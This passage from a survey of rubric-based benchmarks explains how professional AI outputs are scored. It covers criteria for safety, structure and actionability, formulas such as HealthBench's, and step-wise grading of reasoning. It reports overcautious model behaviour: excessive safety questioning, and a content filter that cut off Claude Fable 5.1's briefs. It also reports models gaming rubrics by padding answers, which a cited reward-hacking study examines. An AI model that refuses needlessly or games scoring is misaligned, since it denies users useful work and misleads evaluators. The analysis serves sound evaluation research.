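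A reader therefore cannot use citations as a sign that an overview would satisfy a physician. Supported statements could still be more accurate than unsupported ones. Of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, only 11% were for errors and 89% were for missing content, which good support for other statements cannot make up for. The classifier's mistakes would also weaken any real correlation. Agnoli and colleagues suggest several explanations that their data cannot distinguish between, including that the model answers mostly from what it learned in training, or that it writes the answer first and looks for citations afterwards.

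More access to sources doesn't reliably help with professional questions either. On PRBench's hard finance questions, web search raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from .336 to .347 but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from .266 to .207. Akyürek and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to models that relied on outside material instead of giving a coherent answer. They ran the test only once, so small differences may be noise.

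### Safety

An output can be unsafe because of what it says, what it omits, or its failure to refer the user to someone who can help in time. Each problem needs a different kind of criterion.

A rubric needs negative criteria to penalize dangerous statements. Suppose an answer about a missed dose of warfarin explains the drug correctly and lists the signs of bleeding, but then tells the patient to take a double dose. It could earn full marks if the rubric had only positive criteria. The negative criterion in the table deducts eight points.

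The criterion must also name the specific claim to avoid. HealthBench has a general criterion that an answer contains no factually incorrect information, and 93.4% of the AI Overviews graded on it passed. For 2,065 questions, however, physicians had described specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, such as the advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews made at least one such claim in 22.2% of these cases. Of the overviews that had passed the general criterion, 28% still contained a claim that a physician had warned against. A judge with only the general criterion has to know already that two weeks is too long, whereas the specific criterion includes that fact.

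Negative criteria can also separate models that score similarly on positive ones. For *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had models write briefs for military planners and counted specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Kimi K3 met slightly more of the positive criteria than GPT-6 Astra, 50.7% against 48.9%, but made an average of 5.0 mistakes per brief against 3.1. These counts are less certain than the positive scores because the expert planners who checked the grading agreed less often on negative criteria, partly because a "pass" on a negative criterion confusingly means that the mistake is present.

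A dangerous omission calls for a positive criterion, which an answer fails if it leaves out the warning. For example, a client can lose a case if an otherwise accurate account of the right to appeal omits the deadline. The bank task from PRBench gives six points for mentioning payment cutoff times. A treasurer who follows an otherwise sound plan but misses the central bank's closing time may fail to make the day's payments.

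Rubrics often include a separate criterion for missing escalation because the omission is so serious. Of the 413 AI Overviews on questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9% referred the user to care with appropriate urgency, and about 21 did not. A rubric's scoring rules determine whether one such failure fails the whole answer.

Referral criteria can also make a system look safer than it is. Agnoli and colleagues grouped the questions by risk and found that overviews scored best on the high-risk ones, with 52.4% for accuracy and completeness, compared with 26.7% on low-risk questions. Without the criteria about seeking care, the high-risk score fell to 35.9%, below the 41.3% for medium-risk questions. The overviews were much better at advising people to go to the emergency department than at the rest of the answer.

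#### Excessive caution

A model that refuses every question or sends every user to a professional will rarely say anything dangerous, so a safety rubric also needs to penalize unhelpful caution. Shi and colleagues include such a penalty in their consultation task, where a client tells a confused story and the model has to ask about the missing facts. In a contract dispute with no emergency, for example, the model loses a point for asking a few questions about physical safety, even if they don't distract from the case. It loses at least three points if those questions take over, so that it keeps asking whether the other side might retaliate and never asks who signed the contract. It loses every point if it gives advice on breaking the law.

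Refusals affect scores more when a rubric grades whatever the system delivers. In *MA-Bench*, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's fifty briefs in mid-sentence, all in two of the ten scenarios. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded the fragments as they were, and the model scored .428. Without those nine briefs, it would have scored .510, about level with Claude Opus 5. The higher score is a better measure of how well the model plans, but a planning staff that depends on the system would also receive the truncated briefs, which only the lower score takes into account.

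Safety and factuality are separate criteria, though they are easy to confuse because many dangerous statements are false. A wrong date for a drug's approval is a factual error that harms nobody, while accurate advice on how to avoid leaving evidence is unsafe because it works. An auditor who classed both problems as factual errors would give them the same weight.

### Structure

Law students learn to organize an analysis as issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). In one PRBench question that illustrates this structure, a New Hampshire man filmed a police officer who had searched his house without a warrant. The officer arrested him in his driveway, and prosecutors charged him with felony wiretapping because the video had sound.

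- **Issue:** Is it wiretapping to record an officer in these circumstances without his consent?
- **Rule:** State law protects a spoken communication only if the speaker could reasonably believe that nobody would intercept it.
- **Application:** A driveway is open to public view, and anyone nearby could have overheard the officer, so he had no such belief.
- **Conclusion:** The court should dismiss the charge.

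PRBench grades "legal accuracy", which covers the rule, separately from "application of law to the facts", which covers what the rule means for the client. An answer that states the statute correctly can still lose points if it omits a relevant fact, such as the driveway.

Shi and colleagues argue that grading by IRAC mostly captures surface structure. A model can write a paragraph for each of the four headings even if the rule does not lead to the conclusion. *PLAWBENCH* has 850 questions, of which 750 ask for the analysis of a case, 60 for a consultation and 40 for a legal document. Its rubrics for case analysis grade four parts:

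| Part | What earns points |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The correct legal result, including amounts |
| Facts | Each fact that decides the case, usually 5 points |
| Reasoning | Each step from law and facts to the result, usually 10 points |
| Statutes | Each relevant law or article, usually 5 points |

The parts resemble those of IRAC, but reasoning carries the most weight and the order of the steps can matter. In a copyright dispute over an image, a lawyer must first establish that the law protects the image, because otherwise there is nothing to infringe. The rubric gives no points for reasoning that takes up infringement first. For other questions, the steps can come in any order, as when an answer discusses the four conditions a lawsuit must meet for a Chinese court to accept it.

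Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with the case of a couple who divorced on paper, kept living together and later disputed the ownership of lottery winnings. A judge without a rubric gave a model's analysis 76.5 points out of 80. With the rubric, the same analysis scored 49. It received full marks for its conclusion, but it left out why the couple had divorced, skipped one of the legal questions and cited only a quarter of the required statutes. This is a single example, chosen to make their point. Across the benchmark, the best models' reasoning scores were roughly 6 to 8 points lower on questions that required a fixed order, though those questions may also be harder in other ways.

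Finance has no equivalent of IRAC, but its professionals expect to be able to retrace a calculation. PRBench's category "process transparency and auditability" covers whether a response gives the formulas, steps and data that another professional would need to review, reproduce or challenge the answer. In the bank task, a response earns nine points for explaining that the warning levels come from working backwards from the point of failure. A treasurer needs that explanation to adjust the levels when conditions change.

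Structure criteria overlap with factuality criteria, but an output can meet one and fail the other. Suppose a memo gives a bank's liquidity ratio as 120% with no inputs. The figure may be correct, but the memo fails on structure because readers can't check it. A second memo lists liquid assets of 90 million and net outflows of 75 million and gives the ratio as 112%. It fails on factuality, since 90/75 is 120%, but readers can find the error from the inputs it lists.

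#### Structure and formatting

Headings, tables and bullet points can make an answer look organized when its parts do not connect. *LIFESEARCH* lists a sample criterion under presentation that requires a table comparing two subscription plans, and another under reasoning that requires the report to explain how the cheaper plan's price supports the recommendation, given the user's budget. A report could meet the first criterion with a table of the two prices, without explaining how they relate to its recommendation.

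Formatting is also much easier to check. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) distinguish criteria that a program can decide, such as a word limit or a forbidden term, from those that require reading. Their judge writes and runs a short program to check the first kind. Most formatting criteria are of this kind, so a rubric writer looking for clear yes-or-no items may include too many of them. Shi and colleagues limit form to less than 10% of the points for a legal document, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give no points for order, formatting or style.

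Some formatting is substantive, however. A court may reject a filing that lacks a required section, no matter how good its argument is. PRBench therefore has a category called "procedural correctness" that covers document structure, deadlines and local court rules.

### Actionability

PRBench's "practical utility" category covers concrete guidance, such as next steps, strategies, checklists and examples. In the bank task, advice to watch liquidity and arrange secured borrowing in advance would be accurate but would not earn full marks. The answer must also give at least three numerical warning levels, the order in which to draw on different loans, how quickly each step would take effect and who is responsible for it.

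Irrelevant suggestions can make an answer less useful. In the wiretapping case, a negative criterion under practical utility penalizes answers that raise stock defenses, such as the right to a speedy trial or the statute of limitations. Nothing in the client's story suggests that these defenses apply, and a lawyer with little time before the hearing would have to work out which suggestions to ignore.

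Shi and colleagues describe some legal answers as "factually correct yet operationally unusable". *MA-Bench* gives a detailed example of this from mission analysis, an early step in US military planning in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The staff lists its tasks, the limits on what it may do, its assumptions, the risks and the information the commander still needs.

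Military planners wrote ten fictional crises. For each, a model receives ten to twelve documents, including orders, intelligence summaries and country studies, some of which are incomplete or conflict with each other. It writes a brief of up to 3,000 words. No single brief is correct, so the rubrics list the determinations that a competent staff would make, 1,257 in all. Each criterion belongs to one of twelve planning steps and one of three tiers:

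- **Stated:** One document contains the answer. In a crisis off Cuba, for example, the brief should report that the president has declared a no-fly zone.
- **Synthesized:** The model has to combine several facts.
- **Inferred:** No document contains the answer. The Cuban brief should recognize the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a possible change of regime later.

The judge grades each brief from the criteria alone, without the documents.

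In the Cuban scenario, one document lists seven governments that have offered to help, some with patrols and others by taking in refugees. In its brief, Claude Opus 5 cited the paragraph with this list three times but referred only to "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate and correctly cited, so it would pass a factuality check, but the staff would not know which embassies to call. Claude Opus 5 also asked in the brief whether an aircraft carrier group would be available but did not connect the question to the decision that depended on the answer.

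A document can be ready to use and still be wrong. In the drafting task of *PLAWBENCH*, the instructions come from clients who make unreasonable demands and misuse legal terms. Models often complied, drafting lawsuits for clients who had no right to sue or addressing them to a court without jurisdiction. Such a document is more dangerous than a vague one because it is complete and ready to file, so the client may act on it. Shi and colleagues call this blind compliance and say it explains why models scored lower on plaintiffs' documents than on defendants'. GPT-5, for example, earned 61% of the points for plaintiffs' documents and 76% for defendants'.

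Whether an output is actionable also depends on who receives it and what they can do next. In the consultation task, the model earns points only for asking the right questions, such as whether a loan agreement bears the borrower's signature. In *LIFESEARCH*, nobody replies to the agents, so a run could end without a report when GPT-5.6 Sol or Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro stopped to ask the user for clarification. A rubric therefore has to specify whether the user is available, because that determines whether asking questions is good practice or a failure.

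### Where models scored lowest

Four of these studies report results by category. The table gives the best and worst categories in each.

| Study | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench, November 2025 | Instruction following, practical utility | Process transparency, accuracy, professional diligence |
| *PLAWBENCH*, January 2026 (GPT-5.2) | Facts, 88% | Statutes, 49% |
| AI Overviews, September 2026 | Communication quality, 65% | Completeness, 22% |
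| *MA-Bench*, October 2026 | Limits on action, 72% | Information the commander needs, 31% |

Models did best when they could use material they were given, and worse when they had to supply something themselves. All 24 models in *PLAWBENCH* scored highest on facts, which are mostly in the question, and lowest on statutes, which are not. All of them also scored higher on conclusions than on reasoning. In *MA-Bench*, the models met 58% of the positive criteria whose answer was stated in a single document, 49% of those that required combining facts, and 33% of those that required inference. At least 60% of the failures were plain omissions and fewer than 2% were identified as incorrect or unsupported content, so checking only the claims in these briefs would have missed most of the failures.

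The results on actionability seem to differ between PRBench and *MA-Bench*. Practical utility was among the stronger categories in PRBench, while the models in *MA-Bench* did poorly on the steps that look ahead to future decisions. Different definitions probably explain much of this. A model can earn many practical utility points with a sensible list of next steps, but in *MA-Bench* it has to identify what a commander would need to know before choosing between them. Newer models still had difficulty. *MA-Bench* included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and the best of the twenty systems, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the criteria right.

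A low score in one category may reflect the length of the answers rather than a weak ability. The AI Overviews averaged 283 words, and the physicians had written their criteria for somewhat longer answers, so a low score for completeness was likely. *MA-Bench* limits the length of its briefs, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose by .078 without the limit. The benchmark also has no briefs by human planners, who might miss many of the same points under the same limit.

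Category averages can also hide large differences between topics. When Akyürek and colleagues grouped PRBench's legal criteria by the skill they require, GPT-5 scored .64 on corporate and international tax law and Grok 4 scored .16. A firm choosing a model for tax work would learn more from these scores than from the models' overall scores for legal accuracy.

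## How the criteria are added up into a score

Once a judge has marked every criterion, a formula turns the marks into a score. The choice of formula can determine which of two answers ranks higher. Most of the benchmarks described so far use HealthBench's formula or a variant of it.

### HealthBench's formula

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. *Introducing HealthBench*, a post on the company's forum, credits 262 physicians from 60 countries with helping to build its 5,000 conversations. The conversations have 48,562 criteria between them, or about ten each. The model under test replies to the user's last message, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI first checked against physicians, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes the company's description of the score, which compares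 the points earned with the maximum possible. In full, the score for one reply is:

(points of all criteria met, negative ones included) / (total of the positive points)

The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all conversations, clipped to between 0 and 1. A reply with serious errors can score below 0, and its negative score lowers the average because clipping is applied only after averaging. For example, two replies that score −0.2 and 0.8 average 0.3. If each score were clipped first, they would average 0.4.

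Clipping can hide how badly a weak model did. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A chart by OpenAI gives GPT-4o exactly 0.0 on this version, so the model's average before clipping may have been negative. Scores also differ so much between versions of HealthBench that a percentage means little unless the version is clear. In the same chart, GPT-5 with reasoning scores 67.2% on the full benchmark, 46.2% on the Hard version and 95.7% on the Consensus version, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated.

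HealthBench gives every conversation equal weight, however many points its rubric has. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, instead add up the points earned on all questions and divide by the total available. Suppose a model earns 10 of 10 points on one question and 10 of 40 on another. HealthBench's method gives (1 + .25)/2, or .63, and theirs gives 20/50, or .40. Their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, has 1,536 items in Chinese. Multiple-choice questions on medical guidelines make up 21% of the items but only 8% of the points, so the models' near-perfect results on them (97.5 to 99.7%) hardly raise the overall scores.

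### When a dangerous answer wins

Suppose a patient asks what to do about a missed dose of warfarin, and a rubric has these criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take the missed dose if it is still the same day | +10 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +7 | Met | |
| Advises telling the clinic | +5 | Met | |
| Suggests a pill box or a reminder | +3 | | Met |
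| Recommends a double dose the next day | −8 | Present | |

The positive criteria total 25 points. Answer A earns 10 + 7 + 5 − 8 = 14 points, for a score of .56. Answer B earns 13 points, for a score of .52. Answer A ranks higher even though it could cause a serious bleed, because the points for its good content offset the penalty for the error, an effect called compensation.

A high score in one category of criteria can also compensate for a low score in another. In *ICBCBench*, a benchmark for financial research reports, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) give 80% of the weight to an expert rubric, 10% to whether the cited pages support the report's statements and 10% to the quality of the sources. A report that scores 80 on the rubric and 80 on source quality, but has no citations that support its statements, gets a total of 64 + 0 + 8 = 72. A report with a rubric score of 60, the same source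 quality and perfect citations gets 48 + 10 + 8 = 66. Li and colleagues chose the weights to put analytical quality first, but this means unsupported citations can lower a report's total by at most 10 points out of 100.

The table shows how the two warfarin answers fare under several rules.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench's formula | .56 | .52 |
| Gate | 0 | .52 |
| Separate scores for quality and safety | .88 and 0 | .52 and 1 |
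| Scaling between lowest and highest possible score | .67 | .64 |
| Threshold of two criteria, unweighted | .67 | .33 |

A larger penalty would also work in this case, since at −10 answer A would fall to .48. However, when an author adds useful criteria to the rubric, a fixed penalty for the dangerous error lowers the score by less. Ten points lower it by .40 in a rubric with 25 positive points and by .10 in one with 100.

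#### Gates and separate safety scores

A gate avoids this problem because one serious fault fails the work, however many points it earns elsewhere. In Med Evidence Bench, an answer that makes any of the listed safety errors scores zero. These errors include altering a reported laboratory value, treating a test that nobody ran as if it had a result, and giving advice that could harm the patient.

The drawback of a gate is that one wrong decision by the judge can fail a good answer. If the judge wrongly concluded that answer B recommended a double dose, the answer would lose .32 under HealthBench's formula and its whole score under a gate. Zhao and colleagues compared their judge with three physicians on six kinds of criteria. The judge did worse than the average physician only on safety errors, with a macro-F1 of .906 against .930. The difference is well within the margin of error, but safety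 errors are where reliable judgments matter most for a gate. A gate also treats all listed errors alike, so the list has to exclude errors that don't justify failing the whole answer.

Reporting safety separately keeps more information. The quality score counts only the positive criteria, which gives answer A .88. The safety score is 1 minus the share of possible penalty points that the answer incurred, which gives it 0. Together, the scores show that the answer is thorough but contains a dangerous error, and being more thorough can't raise the safety score. The reader must still decide which model to choose when one is better on quality and the other on safety.

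Zhao and colleagues use a gate and also report a safety score. The ten models they tested averaged .976 on safety, with little difference between them, while the overall scores ranged from .302 to .563. They caution that the high safety scores show only that the listed errors were uncommon, not that the answers would be safe in clinical use.

#### Min-normalized scoring

Akyürek and colleagues use another formula, min-normalized scoring, to compare models within one category of PRBench. It measures where an answer's score falls between the lowest and highest possible scores. In the warfarin example these are −8 and 25 points, so answer A gets (14 + 8)/33 = .67 and answer B gets (13 + 8)/33 = .64. The formula never changes the order of two answers to the same question, because it adds the same number to both scores and divides both by the same number.

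Min-normalized scoring is meant to handle questions that have only negative criteria in a given category. The positive points there total zero, so HealthBench's formula cannot tell the models apart. Min-normalized scores have to be read differently, because an empty answer would get 8/33, or .24, on the warfarin question and 1 in a category that has only negative criteria.

#### Thresholds

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, give no credit to an answer that meets too few criteria. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 unweighted criteria, and the threshold is 10. If an answer meets *s* criteria, its score is:

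max(0, *s* − 9) / 21

An answer that meets 9 criteria scores 0, one that meets 10 scores .05, one that meets 20 scores .52, and one that meets all 30 scores 1. Zheng and colleagues argue that under a plain average, answers that omit essential checks still earn credit for scattered correct points. The eleven models they tested met 39.6 to 52.1% of the criteria on average, but their threshold scores were 17.8 to 32.9%.

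The threshold comes from answers that physicians wrote to 285 of the cases. Other physicians graded these answers, which met 10.19 criteria on average. The median was 9, so at least half of the answers would have scored 0. The physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria on average, a smaller share than any model's answers did. This doesn't show that the models give better advice, because GPT-5.1 graded the models and people graded the physicians. Physicians may also write shorter answers and leave out what they consider obvious. Zheng and colleagues describe the threshold as a measure of coverage, not a standard of clinical safety.

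The method also does less about uneven performance than its name suggests. A model that meets 15 criteria in every case scores 6/21, or .29. A model that meets 5 criteria in half the cases and 25 in the other half also averages 15, but it scores .38 because the stronger cases raise its score more than the weaker ones lower it.

A threshold doesn't fix the scoring of the warfarin answers either. Answer A meets three of the four positive criteria and answer B meets two. With a threshold of two, A's lead grows, since nothing is deducted for its double dose. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

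### Criteria that depend on one another

Adding up points works best if each criterion measures something separate. Chen and colleagues define a rubric as dividing quality into "mutually independent units". In professional work, however, one step often relies on another.

The repaired rubric for the kidney case has 25 positive points: 4 for the baseline of 0.9, 6 for the highest value of 1.3, 6 for the rise of 0.4 and 9 for the verdict. Suppose a report misreads the baseline as 1.1 but finds the highest value, correctly calculates a rise of 0.2 from its own figures and correctly concludes that such a rise would not count as an injury. It earns 6 points, or .24, because the one misread number makes it fail three criteria. A second report that bases its verdict on a billing code, without looking at the laboratory results, scores higher because it earns the 9 points for the verdict, or .36.

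A rubric can deal with this in several ways. One is to make credit conditional, so that the verdict earns points only if the report also has the correct rise. The report based on the billing code would then score 0. Another is to grade each step by the figures the report had reached by then, as teachers often do in mathematics. The report with the misread baseline would then lose only 4 points and score .84. That is a fair grade for its reasoning, but a ward that relied on its output would miss a kidney injury. An auditor who wants to assess both the reasoning and the output needs two scores.

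Rubric writers can also try to remove the dependence when they write the criteria. PRBench's rule against repeated criteria is meant to keep a model from losing points twice for the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues score each medical claim only once per item, and merge or further divide criteria when one causes or includes another. Merging can, however, create bundled criteria.

Conditional credit can also misgrade answers if the supposed premise isn't necessary. Med Evidence Bench grades interpretations of laboratory reports in stages. One stage requires the model to state the relevant medical rule and name a source for it, and the next requires it to apply the rule to the patient. All ten models scored higher on the second stage, averaging .366 against .165 on the first. The prompt had not asked for sources, and the models often applied a rule correctly without naming one. A rubric that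 withheld credit for the second stage whenever the first failed would have given no credit for many correct judgments.

### Why long answers collect points

Most criteria reward an answer for including something, so each extra paragraph is another chance to earn points. Negative criteria, which require something to be absent, do little to offset this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 4,000 answers from a model at eight stages of training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with meeting the negative criteria. Longer answers also contain more claims that could be wrong, and a rubric penalizes only the errors its author thought of.

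Zhao and colleagues tested how answer length affects scores by asking two models to interpret the same cases concisely, normally or in detail. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 800 to 2,500. Scores rose by an average of .058 per 1,000 characters. The rise may not be due to length alone, because asking for detail can also lead a model to include more useful content.

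They then used this rate to adjust the scores of all ten models, deducting points from answers longer than the median and adding points to shorter ones. The ranking on real laboratory reports did not change. On shorter, standardized cases, Kimi K3 took second place from Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro. Kimi K3's score rose from .442 to .456, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro's fell from .453 to .407.

#### HealthBench Professional

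OpenAI built a length adjustment into HealthBench Professional, which it released in 2026. The benchmark has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with patient care, writing or research. Some of the questions are in good faith, and others are deliberate attempts to draw out a bad answer (red teaming).

The KMed team at NAVER, a South Korean internet company, gives the formula in its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026):

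adjusted score = score − .0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

The length adjustment subtracts 2.94 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each additional 1,000 characters. In the KMed team's tests, it lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 67.9 to 57.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 62.4 to 59.1, which put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead. By the formula, Claude Opus 5's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 3,100. The team used a different judge from OpenAI's, so these scores are not directly comparable with others.

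The deduction is half the rate that Zhao and colleagues measured, but their answers were in Chinese, which takes fewer characters to say the same thing. No single rate can be right for every question, because a short answer to a complex case may omit something essential, while a long answer to a simple question wastes a clinician's time. If answer A about warfarin had 4,000 characters and answer B had 2,000, the adjustment would reduce A's score to .50 and put B ahead because of length alone, regardless of the double dose.

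Developers also adapt to the formula. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents that its developers tuned on HealthBench Professional. In their data, the length penalty outweighed the gains for answers above 5,000 characters, but answers below 2,000 had the lowest rubric scores because they left out required content. The developers therefore told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler but never doses, time limits or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. Here the penalty seems to have had the effect OpenAI wanted, though the target length came from the scoring formula and not from clinicians.

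Answer length can also depend on whether the judge adds up criteria or gives a single overall grade. The KMed team trained a model both ways, once with points for each criterion and once with one grade from a judge that had read the whole rubric. Training with points produced answers about twice as long. These answers scored higher on HealthBench Professional before the length adjustment, 68.3 against 64.1, but much lower after it, 44.6 against 53.5. The team suggests that further details eventually stop raising an overall grade, whereas a sum still rises with each additional criterion met.

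The most recent scores come from *InclusionMed* (November 2026), which compares 22 models on five medical benchmarks. It leaves out the original HealthBench because the scores of eight very different models varied too little to distinguish them. The ten models with the best results across all five benchmarks had these length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional.

| Main skill required | Highest | Median | Lowest |
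|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 69.1 | 51.3 |
| Medical understanding | 64.6 | 60.5 | 47.6 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 63.1 | 58.7 | 38.5 |
| Clinical decision-making | 63.6 | 55.5 | 41.9 |
| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 48.8 | 21.0 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 47.0 | 27.6 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in four of the six rows and GPT-6.1 Sol in the other two.

### Rare failures and repeated runs

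DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the lowest score for safety and ethics but ranks sixth of the 22 models overall. An average can hide even a disastrous answer if such answers are rare enough. Suppose a model scores .60 on each of 99 questions about warfarin, then recommends a double dose on the hundredth and meets no positive criterion. That answer scores −8/25, or −.32, but the model's average only falls from .60 to .59. A gate that scored the answer as 0 would not help much, because the average would still be .59. The gate only stops good content from compensating for an error within the same answer.

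A stricter method is to count the cases without any fault. PhysicianBench, one of the five benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, has AI agents work through 100 cases in an electronic health record, with 670 checkpoints in total. An agent passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. Claude Fable 5.1 failed between 3 and 13% of the checkpoints in each category, or about 9% overall, yet it passed only 62 of the 100 cases. The case pass rate is more useful to a hospital than the checkpoint average if somebody has to correct every faulty case, but it counts a poorly worded note the same as a wrong prescription. *CliniCARE-Bench* has a comparable measure, defect-free accuracy, for investigations of patient records.

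Models also answer the same question differently from run to run, so a single run may miss a failure that a user would eventually encounter. Zhao and colleagues submitted each question once and could not estimate this variation. *InclusionMed* ran each HealthBench Professional question eight times and averaged all 4,200 grades for each model. Repeated runs make the average more precise, but it can still hide one dangerous answer among seven good ones.

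One alternative is to use the lowest score from the repeated runs instead of the average. If seven answers to a question score .70 and one scores −.32, the question gets −.32 rather than .57. An error that occurs in one answer out of 20 has a 34% chance of appearing at least once in eight runs (1 − .95⁸) and a 56% chance in 16, so lowest scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

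Another method is to count the cases a model passes on every run. Suppose two models are run three times per case, and each passes 70% of its runs. One always passes the same 70% of cases. The other has a 70% chance of passing on each run of any case, so it passes all three runs in about 34% of cases (0.7³). A hospital could assign the first model the kinds of cases it handles reliably, but would have to check all of the second model's work. CHI-Bench, another benchmark in *InclusionMed*, also has three runs per case but averages them, so it would give these two models the same score.

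Worst-case measures are also more vulnerable to mistakes by the judge. If the judge misreads one good answer out of eight and grades it low, the effect on the average is limited, but that grade may become the worst score. An auditor who reports worst scores therefore needs a person to read the answers that received them.

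## Grading written reasoning step by step

A model can reach a correct output through bad reasoning, so an auditor who has the reasoning trace can split it into steps and grade each one.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has sudden breathlessness and chest pain ten days after a knee replacement. She has no fever, her left calf is swollen and her chest X-ray is clear. A blood test shows a high level of D-dimer, a substance that forms when the body breaks down clots. A doctor asks a model for the diagnosis, and the model writes this invented trace:

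1. Sudden breathlessness and chest pain could mean pneumonia, a heart attack or a clot in the lungs.
2. Perhaps it is pneumonia, which can follow surgery.
3. But she has no fever and her X-ray is clear, so pneumonia is unlikely.
4. Surgery ten days ago raises her risk of a clot.
5. Knee replacement is a common operation.
6. Her D-dimer is high, so she must have a clot in her lungs.
7. The diagnosis is pulmonary embolism.

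The diagnosis of pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) is correct, but step 6 is a mistake. Surgery itself raises D-dimer, so a high value ten days after an operation can't confirm a clot.

### What graders ask of each step

*CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) treats a trace as an ordered list of steps so that professional fact-checkers can correct it. The fact-checker comments on the list, an editing program removes or rewrites the faulty steps, and the model continues from the edited version. Graders use the same kind of list, but nothing in a trace determines where one step ends and the next begins, so the percentage of bad steps depends on how the grader divides the trace. One bad step out of seven is 14%, but if the grader merges the seven steps into four, one bad step is 25%.

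*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) draws on a survey by Jinu Lee and Julia Hockenmaier that sorts the criteria for grading reasoning steps into four groups, each of which can be put simply as one question.

| Question | What the grader checks | The invented trace |
|---|---|---|
| Is it factual? | The statement is true and properly supported | Every statement is true |
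| Does it follow? | The evidence and earlier steps justify the inference | Step 6 fails |
| Does it connect? | Whatever the step relies on has already appeared | All pass |
| Does it help? | The step contributes to the answer | Step 5 fails |

Like the kidney report, Step 6 links true claims wrongly. The patient does have a high D-dimer and a clot, but a high D-dimer does not establish a clot, so the step is not sound. Jiang and colleagues count an inference as sound if it is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, even if it is not proven. A step that said "Her D-dimer is high, which fits a clot but does not confirm one" would pass.

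The third question is used to find steps that rely on a step the model never wrote. Step 7 would have had this fault if it had begun "With a heart attack ruled out".

Step 2 is harder to grade. The patient does not have pneumonia, but the model only raised the possibility and then gave good reasons to reject it. A grader who marks step 2 as an error would penalize the model for doing what a careful doctor does. One way to tell exploration from error is to check whether the conclusion depends on the mistaken idea. Here it doesn't, because the model withdrew the idea in step 3. But the diagnosis does depend on the inference made in step 6, which the model never withdrew.

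### Necessary steps that are missing

As with the claims in an output, checking the steps that are present does not reveal omissions, so the grader also needs a list of what a sound argument must cover. A physician might require five points for this patient:

- Pneumonia is unlikely.
- Recent surgery raises the risk of a clot.
- The swollen calf suggests a clot in the leg, which could have traveled to the lungs.
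- A heart tracing and a blood test must check for a heart attack.
- A CT scan of the lung arteries must confirm the diagnosis.

The trace covers only the first two. It raises the possibility of a heart attack in step 1 and never returns to it.

*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) introduced MedR-Bench, a benchmark that measures both kinds of fault. It has 1,453 cases based on published case reports, 656 of them about rare diseases. Jiang and colleagues count 957 cases that ask for a diagnosis and 496 that ask for a treatment plan. An automated grader computes three measures:

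- **Efficiency:** the share of steps that add something and are neither repetitive nor off the subject.
- **Factuality:** the share of steps that are correct when the grader checks them against medical sources on the web.
- **Completeness:** the share of the reasoning in the case report that the model's trace covers.

The invented trace would have an efficiency of 6/7 (86%) and a completeness of 2/5 (40%). Its factuality would be 100% if the grader checked only the separate statements, and lower if the grader also looked up the rule behind step 6.

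All five models in the study, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, got nearly 90% of their steps right but often left out critical ones. These are early reasoning models, so the figures are a baseline. The completeness measure also depends on the case report. A doctor who publishes a case writes up the reasoning afterwards, knowing the diagnosis, and a model may reach the same diagnosis through different but sound reasoning.

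*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions from public datasets. Ten medical experts wrote and agreed on a step-by-step rationale for each question, which is used as a list of scoring points. A judge looks for each point in the model's explanation, and the final answer does not affect the reasoning score.

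Zhou and colleagues had experts grade explanations written by twelve models, then compared these grades with GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini graded the explanations twice, once with the experts' rationales and once without them.

| | Experts | Judge with rationales | Judge without rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the twelve models' scores | .45 to .76 | .48 to .77 | .82 to .91 |
| Correlation with the experts' scores | | .68 to .87 | .01 to .27 |
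| Rank correlation with the experts' order of models | | .88 | .06 |

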